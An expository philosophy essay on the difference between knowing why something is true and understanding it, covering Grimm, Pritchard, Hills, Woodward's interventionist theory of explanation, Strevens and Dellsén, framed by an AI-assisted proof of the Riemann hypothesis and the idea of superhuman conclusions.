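# Understanding as Grasp of Dependence, and What AI Explanations Can Give

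## Knowing that something is true and understanding why

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Within a day, proof-checking specialists from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). No human has read all 17 million lines of code in this first version of the proof, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said that for now "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

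Mathematicians, then, know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why. The gap between knowing and understanding is an old topic in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Plato and Aristotle wrote about *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge". Since around 1980 several scholars have argued that "understanding" is the better translation, because for Aristotle a person has *episteme* of a thing only if she grasps its cause. Modern philosophers mostly studied knowledge of single facts instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) offers two possible explanations for this shift: the rise of scepticism in the ancient world, and the European wars of religion, which made it urgent to tell good claims from bad ones. Understanding became a separate subject again only at the end of the twentieth century, when philosophers such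 as Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig argued that a theory of knowledge alone leaves out much of what people want from inquiry.

### Four states of mind

The simplest state is knowing that something is so, which philosophers call *knowing that p*, where "p" stands for whatever the person knows. In *Understanding*, Stephen Grimm (2009) gives the example of Mary, who knows that her class starts in an hour. She can know this without knowing who set the timetable or why. We can also say "Mary understands that her class starts in an hour", which means almost the same thing, with perhaps a hint that she is open to correction.

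*Knowing why p* takes more than knowing that p. A person knows why p when she knows a true statement of the form "p because q". Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* gives the example of a father who sees his son break out in hives and struggle to breathe, and who also knows that the boy has just eaten some peanuts. If the father has not connected these two facts, he does not know why his son is ill. He comes to know why when he learns that his son is having the reaction *because* he ate the peanuts.

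*Understanding why p* means grasping the reason why something is so, not merely being able to name it. Suppose you are in a coffee shop and see a woman knock her table with her knee and spill her coffee. Presumably you now understand why the coffee spilled. You could also say whether it would have spilled if she had knocked the table harder, or not at all. If you tell a friend that the coffee spilled because of the knock, she knows why it spilled. But Grimm points out that she could in principle know this and be unable to answer either question. He does not claim that this usually happens. Most adults know enough about cups and tables to work out the answers at once, which is probably why knowing why and understanding why are so hard to tell apart in daily life. His point is that working out the answers is a further step of thinking, beyond believing what one has heard.

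Philosophers usually describe the result of that extra thinking metaphorically, saying that the person "grasps" or "sees" how the knock and the spill are connected. "Grasp" stands for whatever a person must add to explanatory information in order to understand. The main accounts of understanding disagree about what that is.

Finally, a person can *understand a whole subject*, which philosophers often call objectual understanding. Grimm's example is the New York City subway. Somebody who has never been to New York might know the subway's history and all of its routes, yet not know how its parts relate to and depend on one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives a similar example of a student who memorizes facts from a textbook, and so knows a lot but seems to understand very little. It is much harder to imagine someone who understands a subject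 well but knows hardly anything about it.

Most philosophers hold that understanding why something is true requires having the right reason. If you believe that an arsonist burned your house down when the cause was faulty wiring, you do not understand why it burned down, even if the arson story is coherent. The feeling of understanding is also an unreliable sign of understanding. People often believe that they understand how a helicopter takes off or how pedals drive a bicycle, but the psychologist Frank Keil has found that they are often badly mistaken. Bad explanations can produce the feeling, as conspiracy theories often do, and correct ones may not.

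### The child and the fire chief

A long tradition going back to Aristotle holds that moving from knowing that p to understanding why p requires only further knowledge. As the philosopher Peter Lipton put it, understanding takes no special "superknowledge", only knowledge of causes. This is usually taken to mean that a person knows the cause of p if and only if she knows that p because of q. On that reading, knowing why and understanding why are the same state, so anyone who learns the cause from a good authority understands why p.

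Duncan Pritchard devised a case against this view. Grimm retells it as a story about his own family. Their house burns down while they are out. When they come home, the young son asks the fire chief why it burned down. The chief says the cause was faulty wiring, and the boy believes him.

The boy knows that the house burned down, since he can see it. He also seems to know that faulty wiring caused the fire, because the chief is a reliable source and told him so in words he could follow. So he knows why the house burned down. But Pritchard thinks it is plainly wrong to say that he understands why, because the boy "has no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire". If Pritchard is right, knowing why something happened is not the same as understanding why.

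Alison Hills, another philosopher, gives a parallel case that does not involve causes. Suppose that eating meat is wrong, and that a trustworthy authority tells you so and gives the reason, which is the suffering of animals under modern farming methods. You now know that eating meat is wrong and you know the reason. Then somebody asks you whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals raised in better conditions, and you cannot answer. Hills concludes that you did not understand why eating meat is wrong. Many things that people want to understand, such as why a theorem is true, have no cause in the ordinary sense. If the gap between knowing the reason and understanding it appears in ethics as well as in house fires, it may well appear in mathematics too.

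Not everyone accepts the verdict on the boy, since one might doubt that he knows the cause at all. If he has no idea what faulty wiring is, perhaps he does not understand the chief's sentence well enough to believe it, and is only repeating it. In that case he lacks both knowledge and understanding, and the story does not show that someone can have the first without the second. Grimm raises this possibility, though his main reply is that there is a richer way of knowing a cause, which the boy lacks and which is enough for understanding.

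Another worry is that Pritchard's explanation of what the boy is missing asks for too much, because it seems to require some conception of *how* the cause brings about the effect. Bradford Skow similarly argues that you can know that litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid, yet not understand why it turned red, because you don't know how acid turns it red. But most people have no idea how a chopped onion makes their eyes water, and it seems wrong to say that they don't understand why their eyes are watering as they chop one. Grimm thinks that a general demand for mechanisms would rule out most everyday understanding. Paulina Sliwa thinks that people do understand in such cases, though perhaps not very much.

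The onion example does seem to count against any rule that understanding always requires knowing a mechanism, but it gives less support to the claim that the boy understands. The cook knows that her eyes will clear if she puts the knife down and leaves the kitchen. It is not obvious that the boy knows anything similar about his house, such as whether it would still be standing if an electrician had come the week before. So one can agree with Pritchard that the boy falls short of understanding without deciding exactly what he lacks.

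### Why knowledge is easy to pass on

The boy got his knowledge by testimony, which in philosophy means learning something from another person's word. If you tell me that the next train arrives at 4:15, and you are reliable and I believe you, I now know it too. People learn most of what they know about history, medicine or distant places this way. *What's the Point of Understanding?* (Hannon, 2019) draws on Edward Craig's theory of why people have a concept of knowledge. People depend on information that they cannot gather for themselves, so they need a way to point one another to good sources. According to Craig, they do this by saying that somebody "knows".

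Knowledge is easy to pass on partly because a person can know one fact without knowing others related to it. I can know that it is raining without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. To learn about the train from you, I need to understand your sentence and have good reason to trust you, but I do not need your timetable or your experience of the line. You did the work of finding out, which is why Pritchard says that the credit for my true belief seems to belong more to you than to me.

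The same is true in mathematics. If I cannot be bothered to add 207 and 86, I can ask you or use a calculator and come to know that the answer is 293. Grimm treats both as knowledge by testimony or something close to it. He then supposes that you also tell me the sum *could not have been* anything else. I can accept this on your word too, but like anything else you tell me, it gives me one more statement to believe, and I still do not see for myself that it has to be so.

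This suggests that when the chief said the house burned down because of faulty wiring, he was giving the boy a second fact to go with the first. A speaker can pass on that fact as easily as any other, but whether a speaker can ever pass on understanding in the same way is disputed. People are rarely content with the second fact alone, apparently because they also want to see how the cause produces its effect. Pritchard says that someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides will normally keep asking questions until she sees how it does so.

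### Superhuman conclusions

The boy's lack of understanding is temporary. The chief can explain current and heat to him, and if he can't follow the explanation now, he may be able to in a few years. He also lives among adults who already understand how bad wiring starts a fire. With some of the conclusions that AI systems now reach, it is less clear that anyone understands why they are true well enough to explain it.

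A *superhuman conclusion* is a conclusion that people have good reason to accept but could not have reached, and cannot follow, by their own reasoning. An AI system's unsupported guess does not qualify, because people have no good reason to accept it. Neither does the calculator's 293, since anyone who doubts it can do the sum. Whether a conclusion qualifies also depends on which people we mean and when we ask. Readers may be able to follow a result in five years that no reader can follow today. The Riemann proof could be an example, since *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) already links to a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines.

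Suppose a reliable system gives us the conclusion that p, with q as the reason. What would have to be true of us, and of the explanation, for us to understand why p?

The explanation at least has to be correct, which means that q must be true and p must hold because of q. A good record of judging whether p is true does not guarantee this. Chicken-sexers, for example, can tell whether a chick is male or female but may be unable to cite any grounds. An AI system might likewise be right in nearly all its conclusions but poor at giving reasons for them. People who trusted its reasons because its conclusions were reliable would then not even know why p is true.

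If the traditional view is right in its simple form, then to understand, we need only believe the explanation on good grounds. But if Pritchard and Hills are right, we could believe all of a correct explanation and understand no more than the boy does. We would have to grasp it, and people may or may not be able to do that when the reasoning is very long or uses ideas nobody has yet learned.

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that understanding comes in degrees, as Hannon notes, whereas philosophers disagree about whether knowledge does. People rely on differences in understanding when they look for the person who understands a subject best to teach it to them. In *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, Baumberger (2019) builds degrees into his definition of understanding a subject. His one minimum condition is that the person be sufficiently committed to some theory of the subject. Beyond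 that, she can do better or worse along three dimensions.

Elgin's example of low-grade understanding is a second grader who thinks that humans descended from apes. This is false, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. But the child has some grasp of evolution, and is better off than someone who thinks that humans did not evolve. Elgin says much the same about Copernicus, who thought the earth moved around the sun in a circle. Kepler corrected the circle to an ellipse and understood the motion of the planets better, and later astronomers have improved on Kepler. On this view, even the boy outside his burned house may have a little understanding. He can rule out lightning and a stray cigarette, and he knows that the fire had to do with the wires, though not how wires could start one.

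## What-if questions and relations of dependence

The witness to the spilled coffee and the cook with the onion can say how things might have gone differently, but the boy outside the burned house mostly cannot. Some philosophers think explanations consist of this sort of information. The most developed version of the idea is James Woodward's, in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997). He holds that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on by answering *what-if questions*, which ask how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. On his view, information must answer at least one such question to explain anything, and answering a range of them is enough.

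Woodward was arguing against an older theory by Carl Hempel, who thought that we explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the facts of the case, which shows that the event was to be expected. Wesley Salmon found a counterexample. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr. Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so Mr. Jones will not get pregnant. The deduction is valid, but the pills have nothing to do with why he doesn't get pregnant. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, identifies the fault by asking what would happen if Jones stopped taking the pills. He would still not get pregnant.

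### The plant formula

An explanation of Woodward's kind starts with *variables*, meaning properties or quantities that can take at least two values, such as a temperature, or whether a patient took a drug. It also needs a generalization that links the variables, and the values that they actually had. One of Woodward's examples is a formula that relates a plant's height to the amounts of water and fertilizer it gets. With invented numbers, the formula might be:

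height = 10 + 2 × water + 3 × fertilizer

Height is in centimetres, water in litres over the growing season, and fertilizer in grams. If a plant got 5 litres of water and 4 grams of fertilizer, the formula gives 10 + 10 + 12 = 32 centimetres. This calculation only deduces the plant's height. For Woodward, the formula matters because we can also use it to work out how tall the same plant would have grown in other conditions. With 3 litres of water and the same fertilizer, it would have grown to 28 centimetres, and with 5 litres and no fertilizer, to 20. The colour of the pot does not appear in the formula, so if the formula is right, a different colour would have made no difference.

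Some changes don't affect the answer. With 2 litres of water and 6 grams of fertilizer, for example, the formula again gives 32. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, therefore require an explanatory formula to hold under at least some changes that it predicts will alter the outcome.

The plant formula holds only within a limited range. At 500 litres of water it predicts a plant more than ten metres tall, but that much water would drown the plant. At zero litres it predicts 22 centimetres, which is probably too tall for a plant that nobody has watered. The formula also fails if somebody heats the plant to 1,000°C, which is Woodward's own example. He calls a generalization *invariant* under the changes through which it continues to hold. He thinks we can use the formula to explain the plant's height within that range, even if we cannot say exactly where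 the range ends. Woodward points out that physics is in much the same position. Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges, breaks down at distances small enough for quantum effects to matter. He thinks the law and the plant formula differ only in degree.

Relying on invariance lets Woodward do without laws of nature, which is useful because biology and economics have few generalizations without exceptions. But he still needs to exclude generalizations that are true by accident, so an explanatory generalization has to survive changes to the things it is about. Woodward's example of an accidental generalization is the claim that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 were dimes. This would have stayed true through many changes elsewhere, such as in the position of Mars. But it would have been false if somebody had slipped a penny into Clinton's pocket,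 because the penny would not have turned into a dime.

### The barometer and the storm

A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming. In a sense, it even answers a what-if question, since if the barometer were rising today, there would probably be no storm. But the barometer reading does not explain the storm, because both depend on the air pressure.

To deal with cases like this, Woodward counts only what-if questions about *interventions*. An intervention changes one factor in a way that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that factor. Suppose that doctors want to know whether a drug cures a disease. If they give it mostly to healthier patients, those patients may recover for other reasons. If patients know that they are getting the drug, hope alone may help them. The doctors need to assign the drug in a way that is unrelated to the other causes of recovery and that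 can help patients only through the drug. This still counts as an intervention if the drug works by killing a bacterium, because killing the bacterium is part of how the drug causes recovery.

Woodward imagines letting a random number generator choose a high or low barometer reading, moving the dial to that position, and nailing it there. This would not affect when storms occur. Suppose, using invented numbers, that storms occur on 10 percent of all days but on 80 percent of days when the barometer reads low. On days when the nail holds the dial low, storms would occur only 10 percent of the time.

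The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the difference, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. P(storm | low reading) is the chance of a storm given that we *observe* a low reading. P(storm | do(low reading)) is the chance given that somebody *sets* the reading low. A forecaster needs only the first number, but on Woodward's theory an explanation has to get the second right.

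Better predictions do not close this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that two sets of equations can imply the same correlations but different causes. Suppose that an untouched fruit tree's leaf area is always 2 × sunlight. In one theory, fruit = sunlight + 3 × leaf area, and in another, fruit = 7 × sunlight. When sunlight is 4, leaf area is 8 and both theories predict 28 units of fruit. Their predictions will match for every untouched tree. But if a gardener prunes the tree down to a leaf area of 5, the first theory predicts 19 units of fruit and the second still predicts 28. At most one of them is right about what the fruit depends on, and measuring untouched trees cannot show which.

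An intervention doesn't have to be something people can do. Nobody can move the moon, and perhaps nothing in nature could move it without also disturbing the tides in some other way. Woodward still thinks the moon's gravity explains the tides, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out how they would differ if the moon's pull were weaker. But he does require that the change make sense. We have no idea what it would be to turn a raven into a lizard, so on his account the claim that being a raven causes a bird to be black is at best unclear. A better explanation would cite the genes and chemical pathways that produce the pigment, which we can at least imagine altering.

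### Shallow and deep explanations

Some explanations answer more what-if questions than others, and Hitchcock and Woodward use this to say what makes one explanation deeper than another. Suppose a stone takes 3 seconds to fall 44.1 metres. According to Galileo's law of free fall, the height in metres is 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds, and 4.9 × 9 is 44.1. The law explains why the fall took 3 seconds, since we can also use it to work out that a fall from 19.6 metres would have taken 2. But we can't use it to work out how long the fall would have taken on another planet, or if the earth had been different.

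Newton's laws show that the 4.9 comes from the earth's mass and radius. If the earth had the same radius and four times the mass, the stone would have taken 1.5 seconds. With the same mass and twice the radius, it would have taken 6 seconds. Newton's explanation is deeper than Galileo's law because it includes mass and radius as variables instead of assuming fixed values, so it still holds when they change.

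The plant formula is shallow too. It counts only the total water, so it gives the wrong answer for a gardener who forgets the plant all summer and then pours 5 litres on it on the last day. A formula with a separate variable for each week's water would do better, and a theory of how plants grow would presumably do better still.

Depth in this sense is different from covering more cases. If we join Galileo's law to a law about gases, the combined law applies to more things than either alone, but we learn nothing new about why the stone took 3 seconds. Deeper explanations are also not always more accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward note that in biology and the social sciences, generalizations drawn straight from the data are often more accurate than deeper theories in the cases those generalizations cover. So a gardener who just wants to predict a plant's height may be right to prefer the shallow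 formula.

On this account, the boy's trouble may be partly that the fire chief gave him a shallow explanation. The philosopher David Lewis thought that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. Hitchcock and Woodward reply that merely saying one event caused another answers only one what-if question, about what would have happened without the cause. The fire chief's sentence does only this, so the boy can learn little from it except that the house would not have burned if the wiring had been sound. An electrician's explanation would also cover how much current the wires could have carried safely, or whether a better fuse would have prevented the fire.

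### Dependence without causation

So far, all the outcomes have depended on their causes. Jaegwon Kim, in *Noncausal connections* (1993), argued that causation is only the most familiar of several relations by which one event or state determines another. In one of his examples, Socrates dies in an Athenian prison, and at that moment his wife, Xanthippe, becomes a widow in her own home. No causal process ran from the prison to her house, so Kim concluded that the death did not cause her widowhood, even though her widowhood plainly depended on it.

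We can ask what-if questions here too. If the jailer had given Socrates water instead of hemlock, Xanthippe would not have become a widow that evening. Her widowhood depended on his death, and not the reverse, since a divorce the week before would have kept her from becoming a widow but would not have saved him.

According to the Theopolis Institute's *Cambridge Non-Events* (2008), Paul Helm replied to Kim in 1975 that becoming a widow is not an event, because only Xanthippe's relation to somebody else changes. If it is not an event, it cannot depend on other events. This matters for a theory of events, but probably less for a theory of explanation. Whether or not the change was an event, "because Socrates had died" is a good answer to why Xanthippe was a widow that evening.

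Wholes depend on their parts in a similar way. A car engine has the weight it does because of the weights of its pistons, cylinders and other parts, and it would have been lighter with lighter pistons. But the parts do not bring about the engine's weight in the way that warm air dries up a puddle, an example of causal explanation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Explanation*. The air and water interact over time, whereas the engine has its weight as soon as its parts have theirs.

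When one fact holds in virtue of another without being caused by it, philosophers often call the relation *grounding*. In a standard example, the set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates exists, and not the other way round. Lee (2024), in *The Pragmatics of Metaphysics Explanation*, classes all explanations that rest on such a non-causal connection as metaphysical explanations. Hills's example about eating meat seems to belong here. If she is right about the reason, the suffering of the animals makes eating them wrong, but it does not cause the wrongness as a knock causes a spill. The questions her imagined listener could not answer, about fish for instance, were what-if questions about this kind of dependence.

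Outside causation, too, two things can vary together without either explaining the other. Philosophers say that one set of properties *supervenes* on another when there can be no difference in the first without some difference in the second. Kim, quoted in *The myth of the myth of supervenience*, said that supervenience is a surface pattern and "not an explanatory relation". Knowing that one set of properties supervenes on another is a bit like knowing that barometers fall before storms.

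Woodward's theory may extend to these cases. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that all explanations must answer what-if questions, and that an explanation may be non-causal when we cannot interpret its answers as being about interventions. For example, physicists argue that planets can have stable orbits in three-dimensional space but not in space with more dimensions. We learn from this something about what stable orbits depend on, although it makes little sense to talk of intervening on the number of dimensions.

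In other cases we can intervene, but the link to the outcome is mathematical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* discusses the bridges of Königsberg. The city had seven bridges between four pieces of land, and Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk. Such a walk is impossible if more than two pieces of land have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. The city could have made the walk possible by building one more bridge between any two of them, but it could not have changed the mathematics. It is harder to say how what-if questions apply to theorems themselves, which could not have been false.

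### Objections and a rival theory

A common complaint is that Woodward's account is circular, because it uses interventions to say what causation is but defines an intervention in causal terms. An intervention on the water has to *cause* a change in the water, and it must not *cause* a change in the plant's height by any other route. Woodward concedes that he cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, but he denies that the circle is vicious. To know whether I have intervened on the water, I need to know about my watering can and about the other things that affect height, but not whether water affects height. If I had to know that already, experiments could never teach us anything new. This seems right, though it means that the theory offers little help to someone who has no causal knowledge.

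The theory is also substantive, because it conflicts with other theories of causation. It implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause the plant's death. Theories that require a cause to pass energy or momentum to its effect rule this out.

Some of Woodward's verdicts depend on which variables we choose. *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement* (Jansson 2014) quotes his definition of a *direct* cause, which is relative to a list of variables. One variable directly causes another if changing the first would change the second while we hold everything else on the list fixed. Take the drug that works by killing a bacterium. If the list contains only the drug and recovery, the drug is a direct cause of recovery. If we add the bacterium to the list and hold the number of bacteria fixed, the drug no longer makes any difference to recovery, so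 it is not a direct cause. The drug cures patients whichever list we use, so the choice of list affects only whether we call it a direct cause.

A more serious worry is that the theory seems to favour the finest possible detail. If explanations are better when they answer more what-if questions, an explanation that tracks every molecule should always beat one that mentions only temperature and pressure. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake have raised this objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One reply, from Woodward's later work, is that once we know the values of some coarse variables, the finer details may make almost no further difference to the outcome. In that case we lose little by leaving them out. But such variables may not always exist, and where they do not, people may have to choose between an explanation that omits real dependences and one that is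 too detailed for them to follow.

Michael Strevens's rival theory, the *kairetic account*, makes leaving things out part of the definition of an explanation. He takes for granted the causal influences that fundamental physics describes, and asks which of them made a difference to the event. To find out, we write down premises about the causes that together entail that the event occurred. We then remove or weaken premises for as long as the rest still entail it. A rock that breaks a window has an exact mass, speed and shape, but most of that detail affects only *how* the window breaks. The final explanation is something like "a heavy enough object hit the window fast enough".

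We can do roughly the same to explain why the plant is more than 30 centimetres tall. With 4 grams of fertilizer, anything over 4 litres of water would have been enough, so Strevens would replace "it got 5 litres" with "it got more than 4 litres". Woodward would keep the whole formula, because it describes how the height varies with the water. In simple cases the two theories agree about what is relevant. Both leave out Mr. Jones's pills, Strevens's because the conclusion follows without them, and Woodward's because stopping them would change nothing.

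The theories disagree about cases where very different physical processes lead to the same result. A sonic boom can also break a window, but Strevens does not accept "either a rock or a sonic boom" as a premise, even though the breakage follows from it. He requires the processes an explanation covers to be similar in their underlying physics. Angela Potochnik objects that scientists do not seem to care about this. Ecologists apply the same equations to many kinds of predator and prey, though lions hunting zebras have little in common physically with spiders catching flies. On Strevens's account, such equations do not explain very deeply by themselves, but on Woodward's they can explain as long as they correctly describe how the populations would respond to interventions.

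Strevens also holds that all explanations work by giving causal information. He thinks that even in the Königsberg bridges case, the mathematics only represents limits on what causal processes can do. His view is harder to believe about another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, in which you cannot divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 23 is not divisible by three, which does not seem to be a fact about causes.

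Jansson raises a historical difficulty for both theories. Newton's critics, including Leibniz, complained that his theory of gravity had bodies acting on each other across empty space. Newton admitted that he had not discovered the cause of gravity, but he still thought his laws explained the motions of the planets. Jansson finds this position sensible. But if explaining always means citing causes, anyone unsure of the causes should be just as unsure of the explanation, and Newton looks confused. A defender of Woodward might say that Newton was unsure about causes only in a narrow sense, and would have agreed that changing a body's mass would change how it attracts others. Jansson grants that this reply has some initial plausibility but argues that the problem remains. Her objection seems to count more against the claim that all explanation is causal than against the idea of what-if questions.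 Even without knowing what gravity is, Newton could work out how a planet would move if the sun were heavier.

Woodward and Strevens both describe what an explanation must contain. A card with the plant formula written on it would meet Woodward's conditions even if nobody ever read it. One gardener might memorise the formula but not know how to work out what 3 litres of water would have done. Another might never have seen the formula but be able to judge from long experience how the plant would have fared in a drier summer. Whether either of them understands why the plant is 32 centimetres tall depends on what understanding requires of a person beyond the information itself, and a theory of explanation does not settle that.

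## What it takes to grasp a dependence

The gardener who has memorised the plant formula has the right information but can't use it. Nearly all philosophers agree that someone can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for instance by learning it by rote. They disagree about what is missing. Stephen Grimm thinks the memoriser does not see how one thing depends on another, while Alison Hills thinks he lacks certain abilities. Finnur Dellsén, a philosopher of science, says more about what a person has to grasp than about what grasping is. He thinks the person has to grasp a model of what depends on what.

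### Seeing how things could have been different

Grimm starts with the sum of 207 and 86. I can take it on trust that the sum is 293 without seeing for myself that it has to be. Philosophers call knowledge gained by thinking alone *a priori*, and several, including Laurence BonJour and Alvin Plantinga, hold that it requires a separate power of the mind, which they call reason or rational insight. When I use this power, I consider the two numbers and see that they cannot add up to anything but 293. I see a relation between the numbers, and the sentence "207 + 86 must be 293" describes it afterwards.

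In a 1998 book, BonJour still assumed that rational insight is insight into propositions, the things that we believe and that can be true or false. By 2001 he was calling this "a serious mistake". He credited the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who had taken the point from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. Achilles gives the Tortoise an argument, and the Tortoise accepts the premises but not the conclusion. So Achilles adds another premise, which says that if the first premises are true, the conclusion is true as well. The Tortoise accepts this too and still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles could go on adding premises forever, because the Tortoise can accept each one without seeing what follows from it.

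Grimm thinks the phrase "knowledge of causes" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean accepting, on good grounds, the proposition that q caused p. It can also mean seeing how q and p are *modally* related, that is, how a change in q would lead, or fail to lead, to a change in p. If only the second is understanding, then Peter Lipton can be right that understanding is knowledge of causes, and Duncan Pritchard can also be right that the boy outside his burned house might know the cause without understanding.

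Whether the boy understands why the house burned down depends on what he does with the fire chief's sentence. If he only accepts it and repeats it to his friends, he does not understand. But if he sees that there would have been no fire had the wires been sound, Grimm would say that he has some understanding, even if he has no idea how bad wiring starts fires, and that the chief has more.

The example of the chopped onions is meant to make this more plausible. The cook knows that the onions are making her eyes water. A chemist also knows that chopping an onion breaks down certain sulphur compounds and releases them into the air. So the chemist can say that another vegetable with the same compounds would have had the same effect, and that an onion bred without them would not. The cook can't say either of these things, so she understands less. But if we said that she understood nothing, it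 would be hard to explain why the chemist's account is enough for understanding, since the chemistry depends on more basic physics.

Grimm is happy to accept the doubt about whether a boy who thinks no further really believes the chief's sentence. If believing "p because q" requires seeing that a change in q would have made a difference to p, then everyone who knows the cause has at least a little understanding, and the case is no longer a counterexample to the traditional view.

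This sets the minimum for understanding very low, since the boy needs to answer only one what-if question, and the word "because" practically gives him the answer. The parallel with arithmetic is also loose, because I can add 207 and 86 just by thinking, but nobody could find out that way that faulty wires start fires. Grimm says his account of understanding does not depend on the parallel. He also allows that people may seem to see relations that do not exist, and suggests it might be more accurate to say that we grasp our own mental model of the relations. Seeming to see a relation may feel just like seeing one, so what-if questions are probably the only way to tell them apart. Grimm counts seeing as a kind of ability, because a person who sees how things depend on each other can typically answer a range of such questions.

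### Hills's six abilities

Hills explains grasp entirely in terms of abilities. In one of her examples, quoted in Emily Sullivan's *Understanding: not know-how* (2018), you read in a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that she is a mammal because she is a cat. You know all three facts, but you may still be unable to draw the connections between them yourself. Hills says that when you grasp the relationship between a fact and its reason, you have it "under your control".

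She calls this *cognitive control*. According to the list that Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, reproduces, somebody who understands why p, where q is the reason, believes that p and that q is why p. In the right circumstances, she can also:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in her own words;
3. work out that p, or that p is probably true, from the information that q;
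4. work out a similar conclusion, p*, from a similar reason, q*;
5. give q as the reason on learning that p;
6. give q* as the reason on learning that p*.

Suppose again that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer under modern farming methods, and that Anna understands this. She can follow a friend's account of the farms and of why the suffering matters (1), and she can give the explanation in her own words (2). If she had never considered the question and then learned how the animals live, she could conclude that eating them is wrong (3). If she hears that laying hens live in similar conditions, she can conclude that it is probably wrong to buy their eggs (4). If someone tells her only that eating meat is wrong, she can pick out the suffering as the reason, rather than the price of meat or its effect on her health (5). And if someone tells her that buying a fur coat is wrong,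 she can suggest that this is because of how fur farms treat their animals (6).

A person with a good memory could fake some of these abilities. She could give the suffering as the reason because an authority told her to, and she could probably manage a rough paraphrase. The fourth and sixth are much harder to fake because they deal with cases the authority never mentioned. Hills's questions, about fish and about animals reared in better conditions, test the fourth.

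Hills asks for more than Grimm does. To answer most what-if questions, a person starts from a change in the reason and works out the result. Hills's fifth and sixth abilities involve working back from a result to its reason, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. People can presumably be better at one than the other. A gardener might know that a plant will wilt without water but blame the soil when he sees a wilted plant.

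Being able to put an explanation into words is a further requirement. The experienced gardener might pass any test Grimm set him yet be unable to explain anything. Hills discusses the objection that someone with no language could still understand, and Sullivan thinks it is on the right track. Hills is less strict about how a person reaches her conclusions. Anna doesn't have to be aware that she is reasoning from the suffering to the wrongness, and her judgement can even be implicit.

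### Luck and bad evidence

If understanding is a set of abilities, it may not matter how a person acquired them. In Jonathan Kvanvig's best-known example, which Grimm adapts, somebody has falsified all but one of the history books in a room, and by chance you pick up the accurate one. You learn from it that the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America in the 18th century because they were superior horsemen. The explanation makes sense to you, and you can answer many questions about it.

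On a standard view, you do not *know* that horsemanship was the reason, since you could easily have picked up a different book and believed its account instead. Kvanvig thinks you still understand why the Comanches dominated the plains. Morita notes that Hills also thinks understanding is compatible with this kind of luck. This is plausible, since someone who happened to pick the only good French textbook in the shop, and learned from it, can still speak French.

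Hills's six abilities do not mention evidence either. Suppose a librarian you have every reason to trust tells you, mistakenly, that your book is a fake like the others. You ought to stop believing the book's explanation, but you stubbornly keep believing it. It now seems even clearer that you don't know why the Comanches were dominant. But you can still follow, give and extend the explanation as well as before, so if that is all a grasp consists of, you still understand. If you had believed the librarian, you would have stopped understanding, because Hills requires you to believe that q is why p.

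I suspect most people will find this harder to accept than the original story, since we do not usually give much credit to somebody who ignores good evidence. But the alternative is also odd, because it implies that the librarian can destroy your understanding of the Comanches by making a mistake, without changing anything you believe or can do.

Grimm finds the case of the falsified books hard to judge, but he draws a different conclusion from it. He thinks that when we ask whether someone sees how an effect depends on its cause, we mostly attend to whether she sees it, not to how she came to see it. So the reader of the books may have knowledge of causes in Grimm's sense, and some kinds of knowledge may be compatible with luck. Grimm and Hills seem to agree about what the reader has achieved and to disagree mainly about whether to call it knowledge.

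Linda Zagzebski thinks that understanding also differs from knowledge in that a person can check from the inside whether she has it. As Grimm (2006) reports in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, she reasons that to understand is to see a connection, and that it is hard to explain how anyone could do that unless the connection were open to her mental view. But this is hard to reconcile with the widely held view that understanding requires the right reason. A second reader might pick up one of the false books, which gives a neat and detailed explanation of the Comanches' success in terms of their wealth. Everything would seem to her just as it seems to you, but she would be wrong about why the Comanches succeeded.

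### A model of what depends on what

In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén defines understanding a phenomenon, such as heat or an economy, rather than understanding why one particular thing is so. On his account, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive *dependency model* of it, or of the parts of it that matter in the context. The more accurate and comprehensive her model, the better she understands the phenomenon.

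Dellsén uses "model" to mean any structure of information that comes with a key to what its parts represent. It can be a physical object, like James Watson and Francis Crick's model of DNA, or a set of equations. A dependency model represents what depends on what, and can also represent what does *not*. It works like a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, except that some arrows can stand for non-causal dependence, such as grounding. A dependency model of the potted plant would have arrows to height from water and fertilizer, but none from the colour of the pot, to show that height does not depend on it.

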